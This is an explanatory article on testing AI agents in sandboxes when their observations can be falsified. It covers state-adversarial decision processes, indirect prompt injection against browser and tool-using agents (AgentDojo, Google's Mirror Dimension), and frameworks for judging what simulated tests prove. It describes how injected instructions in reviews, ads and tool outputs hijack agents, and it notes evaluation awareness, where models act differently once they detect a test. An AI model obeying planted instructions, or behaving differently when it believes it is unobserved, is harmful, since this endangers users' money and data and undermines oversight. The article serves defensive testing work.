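# Testing AI agents in simulation when their observations can be falsified

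## What a falsified observation is and what a sandbox tests

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes its environment and acts on it. Its observations can be camera frames, sensor readings, web pages, emails or the results of software tools. Someone who can falsify them can steer the agent without changing its code. Trying such attacks on a working machine or a live account may break equipment, injure people or leak private data. Developers therefore try them first in a sandbox, a bounded environment where they run the agent and record what it does. A sandbox may be simulated, emulated or partly real.

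Three examples show how falsified observations can vary. A warehouse robot picks boxes from shelves using a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. An attacker might shine light into the camera so that a shelf appears farther away than it is. A water-plant controller reads the level in a storage tank and switches a pump on or off, and an attacker could change the reading as it crosses the plant's network. A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser, reading pages and then clicking, typing and submitting forms for its user. An attacker might post a product review that contains orders addressed to the agent. Engineers can check a level reading against physics, since a large tank cannot empty in a second, but no similar law limits what a web page can contain.

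### The agent loop

All three agents run the same loop. The environment is in some state, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the action changes the environment, and the agent receives the next observation. The true state is how the environment actually is, regardless of what the agent observes. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting agents that operate graphical interfaces, writes the observation at step t as oₜ = obs(sₜ), where obs extracts a screenshot, a structured description of the screen, or both from the true state sₜ. Language-model agents also keep a memory across steps. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence for such agents, models the language model as receiving, at every step, the user's task and the full record of the agent's earlier actions and observations.

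An observation rarely contains the whole state. The depth camera cannot capture what is behind a box, a single level reading does not reveal a jammed inlet valve, and a screenshot omits the shop's database. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which assigns a fixed probability p(o|s) to each observation o in each true state s. Because one observation leaves the state uncertain, the best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) usually has to use past observations too.

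A POMDP describes a noisy or incomplete sensor well. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) uses one to study how far a sensor's behaviour can drift from the assumed observation probabilities, p(o|s), before a fixed policy loses more than a set amount of value. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* that an adversary is harder to describe this way. A POMDP fixes its observation probabilities in advance, whereas an adversary picks the most damaging observation, given how the agent will respond.

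### The state-adversarial decision process

The usual model of such an adversary starts from the ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the true state. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, a probability p(s′|s, a) of arriving there, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a when it sees s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added an adversary to this model and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP.

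The adversary is a function ν. When the true state is s, the agent sees ν(s) and chooses action a according to π(a|ν(s)). The adversary changes only what the agent sees, so the next state still depends on the true s and the action. If a false reading leads the controller to start the pump, the pump adds water to whatever the tank actually holds.

The false state must also lie in a set B(s), which contains every state the adversary can show the agent when the true state is s. Without this limit the problem can become trivial, because an adversary that can show anything at any time can make the observations useless. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues let each component of the state shift by at most a small amount ε. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) presents a later training method that uses the same kind of limit, and reports that most related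 research does too. For the robot, B(s) might contain every depth image that differs from the true one by at most two centimetres at any point.

For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value V(s) of a true state is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect from there on. It satisfies

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The equation weights each action's average return in the true state by the probability that the agent chooses that action after seeing the false state, then adds up the results. An action's return is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The false state ν(s) appears only in the policy, and the rest of the equation uses the true state s.

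The worst case replaces ν(s) with whichever member ŝ of B(s) makes the right-hand side smallest:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this formula repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges on the worst-case values. They do this by treating the agent, whose policy is fixed, as part of the adversary's environment. The adversary's actions are the false states it can show, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a worst adversary exists under the usual conditions, and it needs no randomness.

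The same viewpoint yields a practical attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a neural network to play the adversary against a fixed agent, using only repeated runs of that agent. On two simulated walking robots, an earlier attack they had considered strong made the robot stop moving, while the learned adversary made it travel in the opposite direction and collect a large negative reward. Training does not guarantee that the adversary finds the worst case, so such a result shows only that the worst case is at least this bad.

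Finding a good policy is harder than finding a good attack. The 2020 paper gives a counterexample with three states and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, the other earns it in the second and third, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every starting state. Under attack its value is 0, because the adversary always shows a state for which the policy picks the wrong action. A policy that ignores its observation and tosses a coin still has a value of 50 from every state under attack. A policy that always takes the action suited to the second and third states has a value of 100 from either of those and 0 from the first. Zhang and colleagues show that no policy based on the current observation alone can have a value of 100 from the second and third states and more than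 0 from the first. An optimal robust policy, meaning one that does best from every state, therefore may not exist.

Earlier work left open whether memory would guarantee a policy that is best from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same example to prove that even policies that use the whole history can fail to be best from every start. If the probabilities of the starting states are given, though, an equilibrium exists, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither the agent nor the adversary can gain by changing its own. Giving both sides memory can raise or lower the agent's value. In a small hand-built game, it lowered the value from 0.25 to 0. In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, the agent's value was 0.857 with no adversary and about 0.759 with an adversary when neither side had memory. Giving both sides memory raised it to 0.817, because the agent could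 use past observations to detect manipulation.

Their algorithm approximates such an equilibrium to a chosen tolerance, but on randomly generated games its running time grew 20- to 30-fold for every two steps added. Testers can therefore compute exact worst cases for small games, but for a robot with a camera or an agent on the open web, they have to search for attacks and may miss some.

The 2020 paper also proves that, for any policy, the value lost to the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that any false state in B(s) can produce. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800. No policy can be worth more than 100 under those conditions, so the bound is informative only if no permitted falsification shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues used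 the bound mainly to guide training, by penalising policies whose actions change across B(s).

### Random faults, tampering and poisoned training

Random error also makes observations differ from the true state, and testers can imitate it by injecting faults at random. An adversary instead chooses which observations to falsify, and a small calculation with the water-plant controller shows how much that choice matters. Suppose the tank is full half the time, regardless of what the controller did before, and the controller trusts its level reading. A correct action scores 1, pumping into a full tank scores −10, and failing to pump when the tank is low scores 0.

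| Readings | Correct action | Pumps into a full tank | Fails to pump | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% flipped at random | 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.2 |
| 20% flipped, only when full | 80% | 20% | 0% | −1.2 |

Half of the random flips happen when the tank is low, where they do little harm. The adversary makes the same number of flips, all when the tank is full. An engineer who tested with random faults would therefore report a loss of 1.2 per step, when the adversary can cause a loss of 2.2. Random tests understate the loss more as the dangerous state becomes rarer. If the tank is full only 20% of the time, random flips leave the average at 0.4, which might seem tolerable. The adversary flips every reading from the full tank and still brings the average down to −1.2.

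The 20% budget limits how often the attacker can falsify a reading, while B(s) limits what the attacker can show in a given state. If B(s) allows either reading in either state and no budget applies, every reading can be false and the average falls to −5. A controller that never pumped would earn 0.5 regardless of its readings and so would beat the trusting controller under all of these attacks, much as the coin-tossing policy does in the three-state example. (A real tank would run dry, which the example ignores.)

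Simulated robots show the same gap between faults and attacks. Zhang and colleagues used a standard method to train an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and then disturbed its observations within one fixed B(s). The average reward was 3,168 with unaltered observations and 2,915 with random noise, so testing with random noise alone would have made the agent look robust. An attack of a type common in earlier work cut the reward to 1,799, and the strongest of the five attacks they tried cut it to 734.

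Timing also matters, because falsifying every observation does not always do the most damage. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid world in which the routes to the reward and the penalty leave one cell in the same direction. An attacker who pushes the agent away from its preferred action at every step also pushes it away from the penalty. To do the most harm, the attacker has to leave the agent's observation at that cell unaltered.

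Corrupting an observation also differs from changing the true state. If an intruder opens a drain valve, the water level falls and a working sensor reports the fall. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues distinguishes attacks on observations from attacks on the true state, from changes to the environment's dynamics, such as a different mass or friction, and from manipulation of the reward signal during training. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a second, independent level sensor would expose a false reading but wouldn't stop water from draining through an open valve. The distinction is less clear for cameras. A patterned sticker on a box is part of the true state, but the attacker put it there to make the robot perceive something else.

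*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which separates poisoning from evasion. Poisoning happens while developers train a model, whereas evasion happens after deployment, when an attacker alters the model's inputs. Corrupted observations belong to the deployment stage. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the deployed model the same pattern to trigger the behaviour. For the warehouse robot, the pattern could be an ordinary object in view of the camera, and a test suite that never includes that object will not reveal the backdoor.

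### Injected web pages

The characteristic attack on browser agents is indirect prompt injection. *AgentVisor* (2026), another defence for language-model agents, distinguishes it from direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and submits the malicious instruction. In the indirect form, the user is honest and the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a study of data leaks in multi-agent systems, credits the description to Greshake and colleagues in 2023. Google wrote in December 2025 that indirect prompt injection was the primary new threat to browsers with built-in agents. It said the attack can appear in places such as malicious sites, user reviews and third-party content embedded in pages, and can lead to harms such as unwanted payments and the theft of sensitive data.

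*AgentSys* (2026), which protects agents by managing their memory, assumes an attacker who can influence anything a tool returns to the agent but cannot alter how the environment moves from one state to the next. These assumptions closely match the SA-MDP, where the adversary controls the observation ν(s) but not the transition probabilities p(s′|s, a).

An example from Choudhary and colleagues shows a case that the SA-MDP does not fit. Bob runs an online shop and asks his agent to copy a customer review, word for word, into a product's Description field. The review includes a sentence telling the reader to paste it into the Title field instead. The observation is not false in the SA-MDP's sense, because the sentence is on the page, the screenshot shows it accurately, and the agent should copy it with the rest. The falsehood is that the sentence is presented as an instruction from Bob. Removing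 it would make the copy incomplete, and an accurate screenshot would not help.

A corrupted observation is therefore an input that an adversary has falsified or planted, so that the agent acts on something other than an honest report of the true state. We can make the review fit the formalism by taking s to be the page without the attacker's text and B(s) to be the set of all pages the attacker could produce by writing a review. But B(s) then has no small radius ε, because a short sentence can change the meaning of a whole page.

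Two other SA-MDP assumptions also don't hold for injected text. The adversary in an SA-MDP wants to minimise the agent's total reward, whereas someone who injects text usually wants one particular thing, such as a payment or a password. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The 2020 paper also uses memoryless policies, which respond only to the current observation, whereas planted text stays in the agent's record of the session and can influence every later step.

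For both robots and browsers, a test result depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. B(s) expresses what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know the system fully, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to send it inputs and see the outputs, with a range of gray-box cases in between. Choudhary and colleagues give their attacker full control of the reviews and advertisements on a page, knowledge of the agent's design and defences, and the freedom to adapt as the agent works. The attacker cannot change the shop's own buttons and field labels. A result under that threat model would not cover an attacker who had broken into the shop's server.

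### Kinds of sandbox

Developers use several kinds of test environment, and many sandboxes combine them.

- A simulator is a program that models an environment and computes what the agent sees next. For the robot, it would generate depth images of a virtual warehouse.
- An emulator reproduces a particular device or piece of software closely enough that other programs can work with it as they would with the original. Plant engineers can use one to run real network protocols without a plant.
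- A digital twin is a virtual model that data flows link to a physical or planned asset. A twin of the water plant would follow the real tank's measurements.
- A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real controllers, sensors or actuators to a simulated environment.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging which conclusions a sandbox result supports, describes a hardware-in-the-loop test of a warehouse robot much like the one above. The robot's actual control software runs in a modelled warehouse, while a real gripper handles a contained load inside a guarded cell. The experimenters inject delays and record forces, and a safety relay trips if contact exceeds the permitted limit. Singh and colleagues also warn that a digital twin's data connections can give attackers new ways in.

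For browser agents, the sandbox is usually a set of working websites that the testers control. Choudhary and colleagues ran their protected agent 6,000 times on tasks from four such sites, and it completed 53.6% of them, against 55.1% for an unprotected agent. Those runs contained no attacks, so they measured only how much the protection reduced the agent's usefulness. The claim that the protection works rests on a separate formal argument. SecurityWeek reported that Google, by contrast, tests the agent in its Chrome browser against malicious sandboxed sites that an automated system generates.

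In a sandbox, the testers write the falsification themselves and also record the true state, so they can compare what the agent saw, what it did and what then happened. Field tests often lack this advantage. In a real plant, for example, a false reading may be the only record of the water level.

### Four questions in one

Whether a sandbox "can safely test" an agent against falsified observations combines four questions, and a sandbox can do well on one and badly on another. Singh and colleagues list three of them, containment, coverage and transfer, among the assumptions behind any conclusion from a sandbox.

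A sandbox is contained if nothing done in it can cause harm outside it. A simulated tank can't spill real water, but during a test a real gripper can crush a hand, and a browser agent with a working password can send real email.

Coverage of attacks means whether the testers tried what a real attacker would try. In the tank example, the tests fail on coverage if the engineer uses only random faults. The reported average will then be too high, even if the simulation is exact in every other respect.

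A result transfers to reality if it would be the same outside the simulation. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a result measured in simulation and the same result measured in the real environment. Simulation can overstate how well an attack works, since a falsified depth image that fools the simulated robot may fail under warehouse lighting. It can also understate it if the simulator leaves out flaws in the real camera that would let the attack succeed.

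Sandbox results are good evidence about real use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. A pump controller with a fixed rule responds to a given reading the same way wherever it runs, but a language model may detect signs that its surroundings are artificial and act differently. Researchers call an agent's belief that it is in a test or simulation, whether right or wrong, evaluation awareness. If a browser agent ignores a planted instruction because the shop's address looks like a test server, that is poor evidence that it would ignore the instruction in a real shop.

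## The case for doing most of the testing in simulation

On one view, developers should try most attacks in a simulated environment and keep live tests for a small number of final checks. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains why Google's Chrome security team took this view when it built its test environment for browser agents. Training and evaluating such an agent requires continuously running thousands of actions across hundreds of websites. The team considers it ineffective to do this on the live web, because the web keeps changing, and irresponsible, because an agent with free access to it can do harm. The team also wants every run to start from the same clean state.

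If an agent buys a kettle while being tested in a live shop, it spends money, reduces the stock and may change what the shop recommends in the next run. To test an injected review, the tester would have to post it where real customers and their agents could read it. The risks are greater with a real warehouse robot, since a collision can injure someone or damage the robot before the tester can repeat the experiment. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, which presents a simulated web of connected applications, argues that rigorous security testing needs more reproducibility than the live web can offer.

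Simulation also gives the tester more control. Besides recording the true state, the tester can alter any value before it reaches the agent, at any step. In a real water plant, an engineer might be able to falsify the level reading but not the flow meter reading. The tester can falsify both in a simulated plant because they are variables in a program.

The tester can also run the same case with and without the attack, which makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose a browser agent completes 70 of 100 tasks on clean pages and 60 of 100 under attack. If the live sites changed between the two sets of runs, the tester has to treat them as separate samples. The standard error of the 10-point difference is then √(0.7 × 0.3/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 6.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. In a simulation, the tester can run the same 100 cases twice from the same starting states.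 Suppose 60 tasks succeed both times, 30 fail both times and 10 succeed only on the clean pages. If the attack had no effect, each of those 10 tasks would have been just as likely to succeed only under attack, and the chance of all 10 succeeding only on the clean pages would be 1 in 1,024.

### Simulated tools

The first sandboxes of this kind for language-model agents took little work to build because another language model simulated the tools. The best known is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023. When the agent calls a tool, for example to transfer money, a second model writes a plausible result, so nobody has to build a working banking system. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a later study that used ToolEmu, lists simulated tools for banking, patient records, smart locks and traffic control. In these tests, the user's instructions are honest but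 incomplete, and the danger is that the agent acts on an unjustified assumption.

A model that simulates a tool's responses can produce failures that would never happen in reality. Ruan and colleagues had people check the failures that ToolEmu found, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives the resulting false positive rate as 31.2%. More than two-thirds of the reported failures were therefore realistic, which is a useful yield for a sandbox with no working tools. The check did not measure how many real failures ToolEmu missed.

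Injected instructions cause a further problem for this design. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an injection might fool the model that plays the tools as well as the agent. ToolEmu also uses a language model to score the results, and a particularly successful injection might hijack that model too.

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore wrote AgentDojo's tools as ordinary program code. AgentDojo has four environments: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and an online bank. Each environment's state is a set of data objects, such as an inbox and a calendar, which the agent reads and changes through the tools. Some parts of the state, such as the body of an email, are placeholders for the attacker's text.

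Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might want the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send money to the attacker's account. The first version had 97 tasks and 27 goals across four environments. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave (40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 tests. Every task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which helps testers place an injection where the agent will read it. After a run, a short program inspects the state to check whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker's goal was met, so the agent cannot pass merely by reporting that it ignored the attack. Testers also run each task without an attack, since an agent that fails at everything would otherwise look secure.

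Debenedetti and colleagues used this control in an experiment with GPT-4o, then a leading model. They injected a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task first. With no names in the message, the attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Adding the correct names of the user and the model raised this only to 47.7%, but getting the user's name wrong cut it to 23.2%. Because the tasks and goals stayed the same, the testers could attribute the drop to the wrong name.

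The models in that study are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacker goals. It also says that AgentDojo checks whether an agent can achieve the attacker's goal when the user openly asks for it. Without this check, a tester could mistake the agent's inability to achieve the goal for a successful defence. A US government version, *agentdojo inspect*, added a terminal environment for testing whether an attacker can run code remotely, as well as attacks that steal data in bulk. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in the same four environments, a comparison that would be hard to make fairly on websites that change from week to week.

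Language models are still used to simulate tools. *CM2* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents, calls this the dominant approach where real tools would take too much engineering, and cites a small specialised model that simulates more than 20,000 tools. Researchers have also begun to test these simulators. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gives a language model a state and an action, and tests whether it can predict the next state and the tool's response reliably enough to replace a real program. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked its simulated tools against 50 recorded interactions with the real ones.

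Other developers generate the scenarios automatically but still implement the tools in code. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates tests in which the agent has safe tools, tools that cross a boundary and tools that could then do serious damage. All of these tools only change values in the computer's memory, without contacting a real service or using a real password.

### Chrome's Mirror Dimension

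AgentDojo's tools return text, but a browser agent works with whole pages and often has to find them itself. In Google's example, a user asks the agent to go to their YouTube account and download the latest episode of a podcast. The user gives no address, so the agent has to work out that it should open www.youtube.com. If the testers told it to open an obvious test address instead, the test would skip that step, and the agent might also realise it was being tested.

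Mirror Dimension lets the agent open the real address and intercepts the request:

1. The agent uses a copy of Chrome that runs without a visible window inside gVisor, software that isolates a program from the computer it runs on.
2. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches the internet and sends it to a local proxy, a program that answers in the website's place.
3. Chrome would normally block this, because criminals can use the same technique to impersonate a bank. The proxy therefore creates a security certificate for the requested site on the spot. The certificate traces back to a root certificate that the engineers installed in this copy of Chrome beforehand.
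4. Chrome accepts the certificate, and the proxy serves a website that Google has generated.

An attacker on the network could not install such a root certificate on an ordinary user's device without already having administrator access. The engineers can install one because they control the whole sandbox.

The sandbox contains thousands of simulated websites, including shops, social media feeds and recipe sites. AI agents build them too. A person describes what a user should be able to do on the site, and a research agent turns this into a specification. A shop's specification might require product filters, a cart that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then click through the site in a browser and report faults, such as a form that accepts invalid input or a page that breaks on a small screen. They check again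 after each repair, since a repair can introduce new faults.

Because Google runs the web server, it can plant an instruction anywhere the agent might read it, including in visible text, images, accessibility labels (which describe parts of a page to screen readers) and the responses of tools that a website offers directly to agents. The attack can begin at any step, so an agent might browse several harmless pages before it reaches the instruction at the checkout. According to the trade site Mediasat, engineers first selected each attack through a parameter in the page's address, but models often detected it. They now put the attack's identifier in a request header, which leaves the address unchanged.

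Mediasat reports that a security engineer can create and test a few dozen attacks a day by hand, whereas the automated system generates more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer. The larger number helps most in finding rare failures. If one attack in 1,000 would succeed, 30 independent attempts have about a 3% chance of including a success, and 1,000 have about a 63% chance. The real gain is probably smaller, because variants of one idea tend to fail together.

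The figure of 1,000 does not show that results from the simulated sites agree with results on the live web. The critic agents check whether a site works properly, not whether an attack that fails there would also fail on the real site. Google did not disclose how often its agent passed or failed the tests, as the Hindi-language news site Live Hindustan pointed out.

A large supply of tests is still useful for checking fixes. Xakep's *Google добавляет новую защиту для агентного ИИ в Chrome* (2025) described Google's earlier system of generated sites and attacks, which focused on lasting harm such as payments and stolen passwords. The system immediately showed engineers how often attacks succeeded, and they could send out fixes through Chrome's automatic updates. After a fix, a tester with a resettable sandbox can replay the attack that prompted it and all the earlier ones.

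### Searching for a failure

Generating many variants is wasteful if the results of one test do not guide the next. Engineers who test vehicles and industrial controllers often use a more directed method called falsification. This means trying to refute the claim that a system obeys a stated rule, and is unrelated to falsified readings. A program searches for a simulated run that breaks the rule, and engineers can replay and study any such counterexample.

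Many search methods measure how close each run came to breaking the rule. Suppose the water-plant controller must keep the tank's level below four metres. A run that peaks at 3.2 metres has a margin of 0.8, and one that peaks at 3.7 has a margin of 0.3. The search then tries conditions similar to those of the second run. It has found a counterexample once the margin reaches zero.

This works well when the input is a short list of numbers, but cameras and laser scanners are harder. A tester cannot write out a car's sequence of sensor images in advance, because each image depends on where the car is, and so on how it responded to earlier images. If the car steers differently than the tester expected, the remaining images show the view from the wrong place. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches over environments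 and lets the simulator produce the images. In its model, the observation is z = h(ξ, env), where ξ is the state of the car and env describes everything outside it. The controller chooses an action u = g(z), and the car's state changes at the rate f(ξ, u, env). The search looks for an env in which the resulting run breaks the rule, and it does not require knowledge of how the controller g works.

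They tested the method on a simulated car whose neural network had learned to steer along a winding track using laser-scan images. The search looked for ways to place three round obstacles that would make the car crash. It starts with one arrangement, simulates the drive and then moves some of the obstacles. The car's behaviour cannot change until its scanner detects a difference, so the simulator keeps the run up to that moment and recomputes only the rest. Repeating this produces a branching tree of arrangements. In the most efficient version, 80% of the time the search extends the arrangement that seems closest to causing a crash, and otherwise it explores in random directions.

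Elimelech and colleagues compared this tree search with random placement and two established methods, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation. The genetic algorithm combines and alters the most promising arrangements, while Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of which arrangements are dangerous. The table shows the average effort needed to find one crash, over 20 attempts per method. A control step is one cycle in which the car reads its scanner and steers.

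| Method | Tests, short track | Tests, long track | Control steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 84 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Tree search | 57 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, the tree search needed fewer than half as many tests as random placement and about a third of the simulated driving. Random placement averaged 240 tests per crash, so about one random arrangement in 240 causes a crash. An engineer who tried 100 random arrangements would have roughly a two-in-three chance of seeing no crash. If the tests used a real car, each search would end in a real collision.

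This experiment had no attacker. The obstacles moved, but the scanner reported them accurately. The same method could search for attacks if env also described what an attacker can do. For the warehouse robot, env could include a light's position, its brightness and the moment it comes on. The simulator would then have to model how the light distorts the depth image, and the search would return an attack together with the accident it causes.

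A search that finds nothing does not prove that the controller is safe. Reachability analysis can sometimes prove that a system never enters an unsafe state, but it needs a model of the system's dynamics. Elimelech and colleagues also note that the problem is undecidable in general, which limits such proofs to fairly simple systems. For a complex controller, searching a simulator is often the practical alternative.

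### Exact copies

Supporters of simulation also argue that software environments, unlike physical ones, can be copied bit for bit, because a website, an inbox or a bank's ledger is already data. If a company tests an agent on a copy of its own web shop, with the same code, database and settings, the agent gets the same pages as it would from the live shop. Before allowing an action on the live shop, the company can also try it on the copy, record exactly what changed and undo it.

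A robotics team has only approximate versions of these tools. Its simulator estimates friction, lighting and sensor noise, and nobody can undo a real collision. If the argument is right, robot developers can only reduce the sim-to-real gap, while software developers can eliminate it for any system they can copy.

Most agents also depend on systems that their developers cannot copy. The shop's checkout contacts a payment company and a courier, and the tester has to write substitutes for both. Other people also keep changing the live shop, so a copy made on Monday lacks Tuesday's customer reviews. Google's agents write Mirror Dimension's sites from specifications, so it is not an exact copy of the web either.

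The copy also doesn't include the attacker. Even a perfect copy of the shop contains only the malicious reviews that the testers thought to write or their software generated, and a real attacker can study the agent and write a different one.

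## The case that a simulation supports only narrow claims

Singh and colleagues regard every sandbox test as an experiment on a stand-in for the deployed system, even when the stand-in is an exact copy. They say the result holds only under assumptions that testers should write down. They accept that simulation is useful but object to treating a pass in the simulator as proof that an agent is safe to deploy.

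### Stating the claim

They describe any sandbox in eight parts. A team that tests the warehouse robot against falsified depth images, in a fully simulated warehouse, could fill them in like this:

- The system under test is the robot's control software.
- The environment is the virtual warehouse, including the simulated depth camera.
- The boundary is an isolated computer, from which no command can reach a real motor.
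- The controllable variables are the shelf positions, the robot's speed and the falsified depth values.
- The monitoring layer records the true distance to every shelf, the depth image and any collision.
- The interventions are a reset after each run and an emergency stop.
- The artifacts are the records that the team keeps, such as scenario files, software versions and logs.
- The residual risk is whatever can still go wrong, including the chance that the result does not hold for a real camera.

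Keeping these parts separate makes it harder to mistake thorough paperwork for good evidence. A regulator can supervise a trial closely even if nobody has checked whether the simulated camera resembles the real one.

A properly stated claim begins with the sandbox, the assumptions, the interventions and the method of measurement. It then gives the property that the system showed, the scenarios in which the system showed it, and the uncertainty. It ends with the deployment claim, which the result supports but does not prove.

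For the robot, the team might report that the control software kept it at least 10 centimetres from every shelf in 1,000 simulated runs. The team would reset the simulator between runs, shift depth readings by up to two centimetres and measure distances from the simulator's true state. If those runs are a random sample of such cases, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, using the common rule of thumb that the limit is 3/n after n runs without a failure. Assuming that the simulated camera and brakes behave like the real ones, this supports the claim that the robot can work safely where someone may shine light into its camera.

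### Six kinds of assumption

The assumptions in such a claim are of six kinds, and falsified observations can cause trouble with each.

Fidelity means that the simulator reproduces whatever matters for the claim. A simulator with convincing shadows can still lack it if it models an attack wrongly. Suppose the attack is a lamp shone at a camera that measures distance, and the simulator represents it by adding a few centimetres to every distance. A real lamp might instead blind part of the sensor and leave holes in the image. Software that tolerates a small shift may steer straight into an area where the distances are missing.

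If testers plant instructions only in a shop's customer reviews, the test is incomplete, because a real attacker might put them in a paid advertisement on the same page.

Observability means that the testers recorded what actually happened. A test on a physical water rig lacks it if the log contains only the falsified water-level reading. Singh and colleagues therefore list sensor attacks as a threat to the test's measurements as well as to the agent.

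Containment matters when, for example, a planted email tells an agent to forward its user's files, because the test is harmless only if the agent's mail cannot leave the sandbox. The testers need a record that a suitable firewall was active during the run, not just evidence that they had one.

The team also needs a reason to assume that simulated results transfer to the real system, and repeatability doesn't provide one. The team can replay a simulated spoofing attack a hundred times from the same random seed and get the same near miss each time without learning how the real camera responds.

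Governance concerns who can inspect the evidence and how it reaches the decision-makers. If a supplier reports the 95 spoofing attacks its robot withstood but omits the five it did not, the report's conclusion can be wrong even if every log in it is genuine.

According to Singh and colleagues, a result misleads readers when one of these assumptions is unstated, because they assume the most favourable version. They may mistake the modelled camera for the real one, or the tested attacks for all possible attacks.

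### The weakest-link rule

To grade a deployment claim, Singh and colleagues divide the evidence into fifteen dimensions. These include sensing fidelity, timing, network realism, the behaviour of motors and machinery, attack injection, containment, sim-to-real transfer and audit records. Each dimension gets one of four grades:

- Strong requires documented measurements that an outsider can review.
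- Moderate means that the capability is documented and plausible, but the validation is incomplete.
- Weak covers partial or indirect evidence, and evidence that misses the main threat.
- Absent means that the necessary evidence does not exist. A dimension with too little public evidence to judge also counts as Absent.

The rule gives the deployment claim the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs:

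L(D) = min over d in Rel(D) of e(d)

Here D is the deployment claim, e(d) is the grade of dimension d, and Rel(D) is the set of necessary dimensions, those whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for D. Improving any dimension other than the weakest leaves L(D) unchanged. If several dimensions tie for the lowest grade, all of them must improve before L(D) does. The move from simulation to real hardware and the move from hardware to the field each count as a further link.

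Singh and colleagues apply the rule to four example sandboxes, asking how far a good result in each would support a claim about real use. They ran no new experiments.

CARLA is a simulator for self-driving cars. SWaT is a six-stage water-treatment testbed with real controllers, sensors and actuators. WebArena lets a language-model agent use working websites that the testers host themselves, and ToolSandbox gives it simulated tools that keep their state between calls. The last example uses the simulation tools Isaac Lab and SIMPLER to test a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

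| Sandbox | Tempting claim | Weakest necessary evidence | Grade | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | The driving software is safe on city streets | Timing; transfer to the road | Weak | The software handled the modelled scenarios in the recorded runs |
| SWaT | An attack detector will protect another water plant | Match to the attacks that plant would face; transfer between plants | Weak | The detector performed this well on this plant and these attacks |
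| WebArena and ToolSandbox | The agent can safely use a person's real accounts | Containment with real accounts | Absent | The agent completes the tasks with sandboxed tools |
| Isaac Lab and SIMPLER | The robot can safely work alongside people | Contact and machine response; timing; attacks and faults | Weak | The robot's results on ordinary tasks are comparable within the tested conditions |

Realism alone is not enough to support a broad claim. In SWaT, water flows through real equipment and the attacks have physical effects. Singh and colleagues graded it Strong on six dimensions in the first version of their paper, yet the claim about another plant still came out Weak. The detector had faced one fixed set of attacks on one plant, which a more realistic testbed would not change.

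The web agent gets the lowest grade, Absent, because it never holds a real password and its simulated tools have no irreversible effects. The test suites also rarely contain injected instructions. A developer could fill that gap by adding AgentDojo's attacks, but the grade would stay the same because AgentDojo's bank is simulated too.

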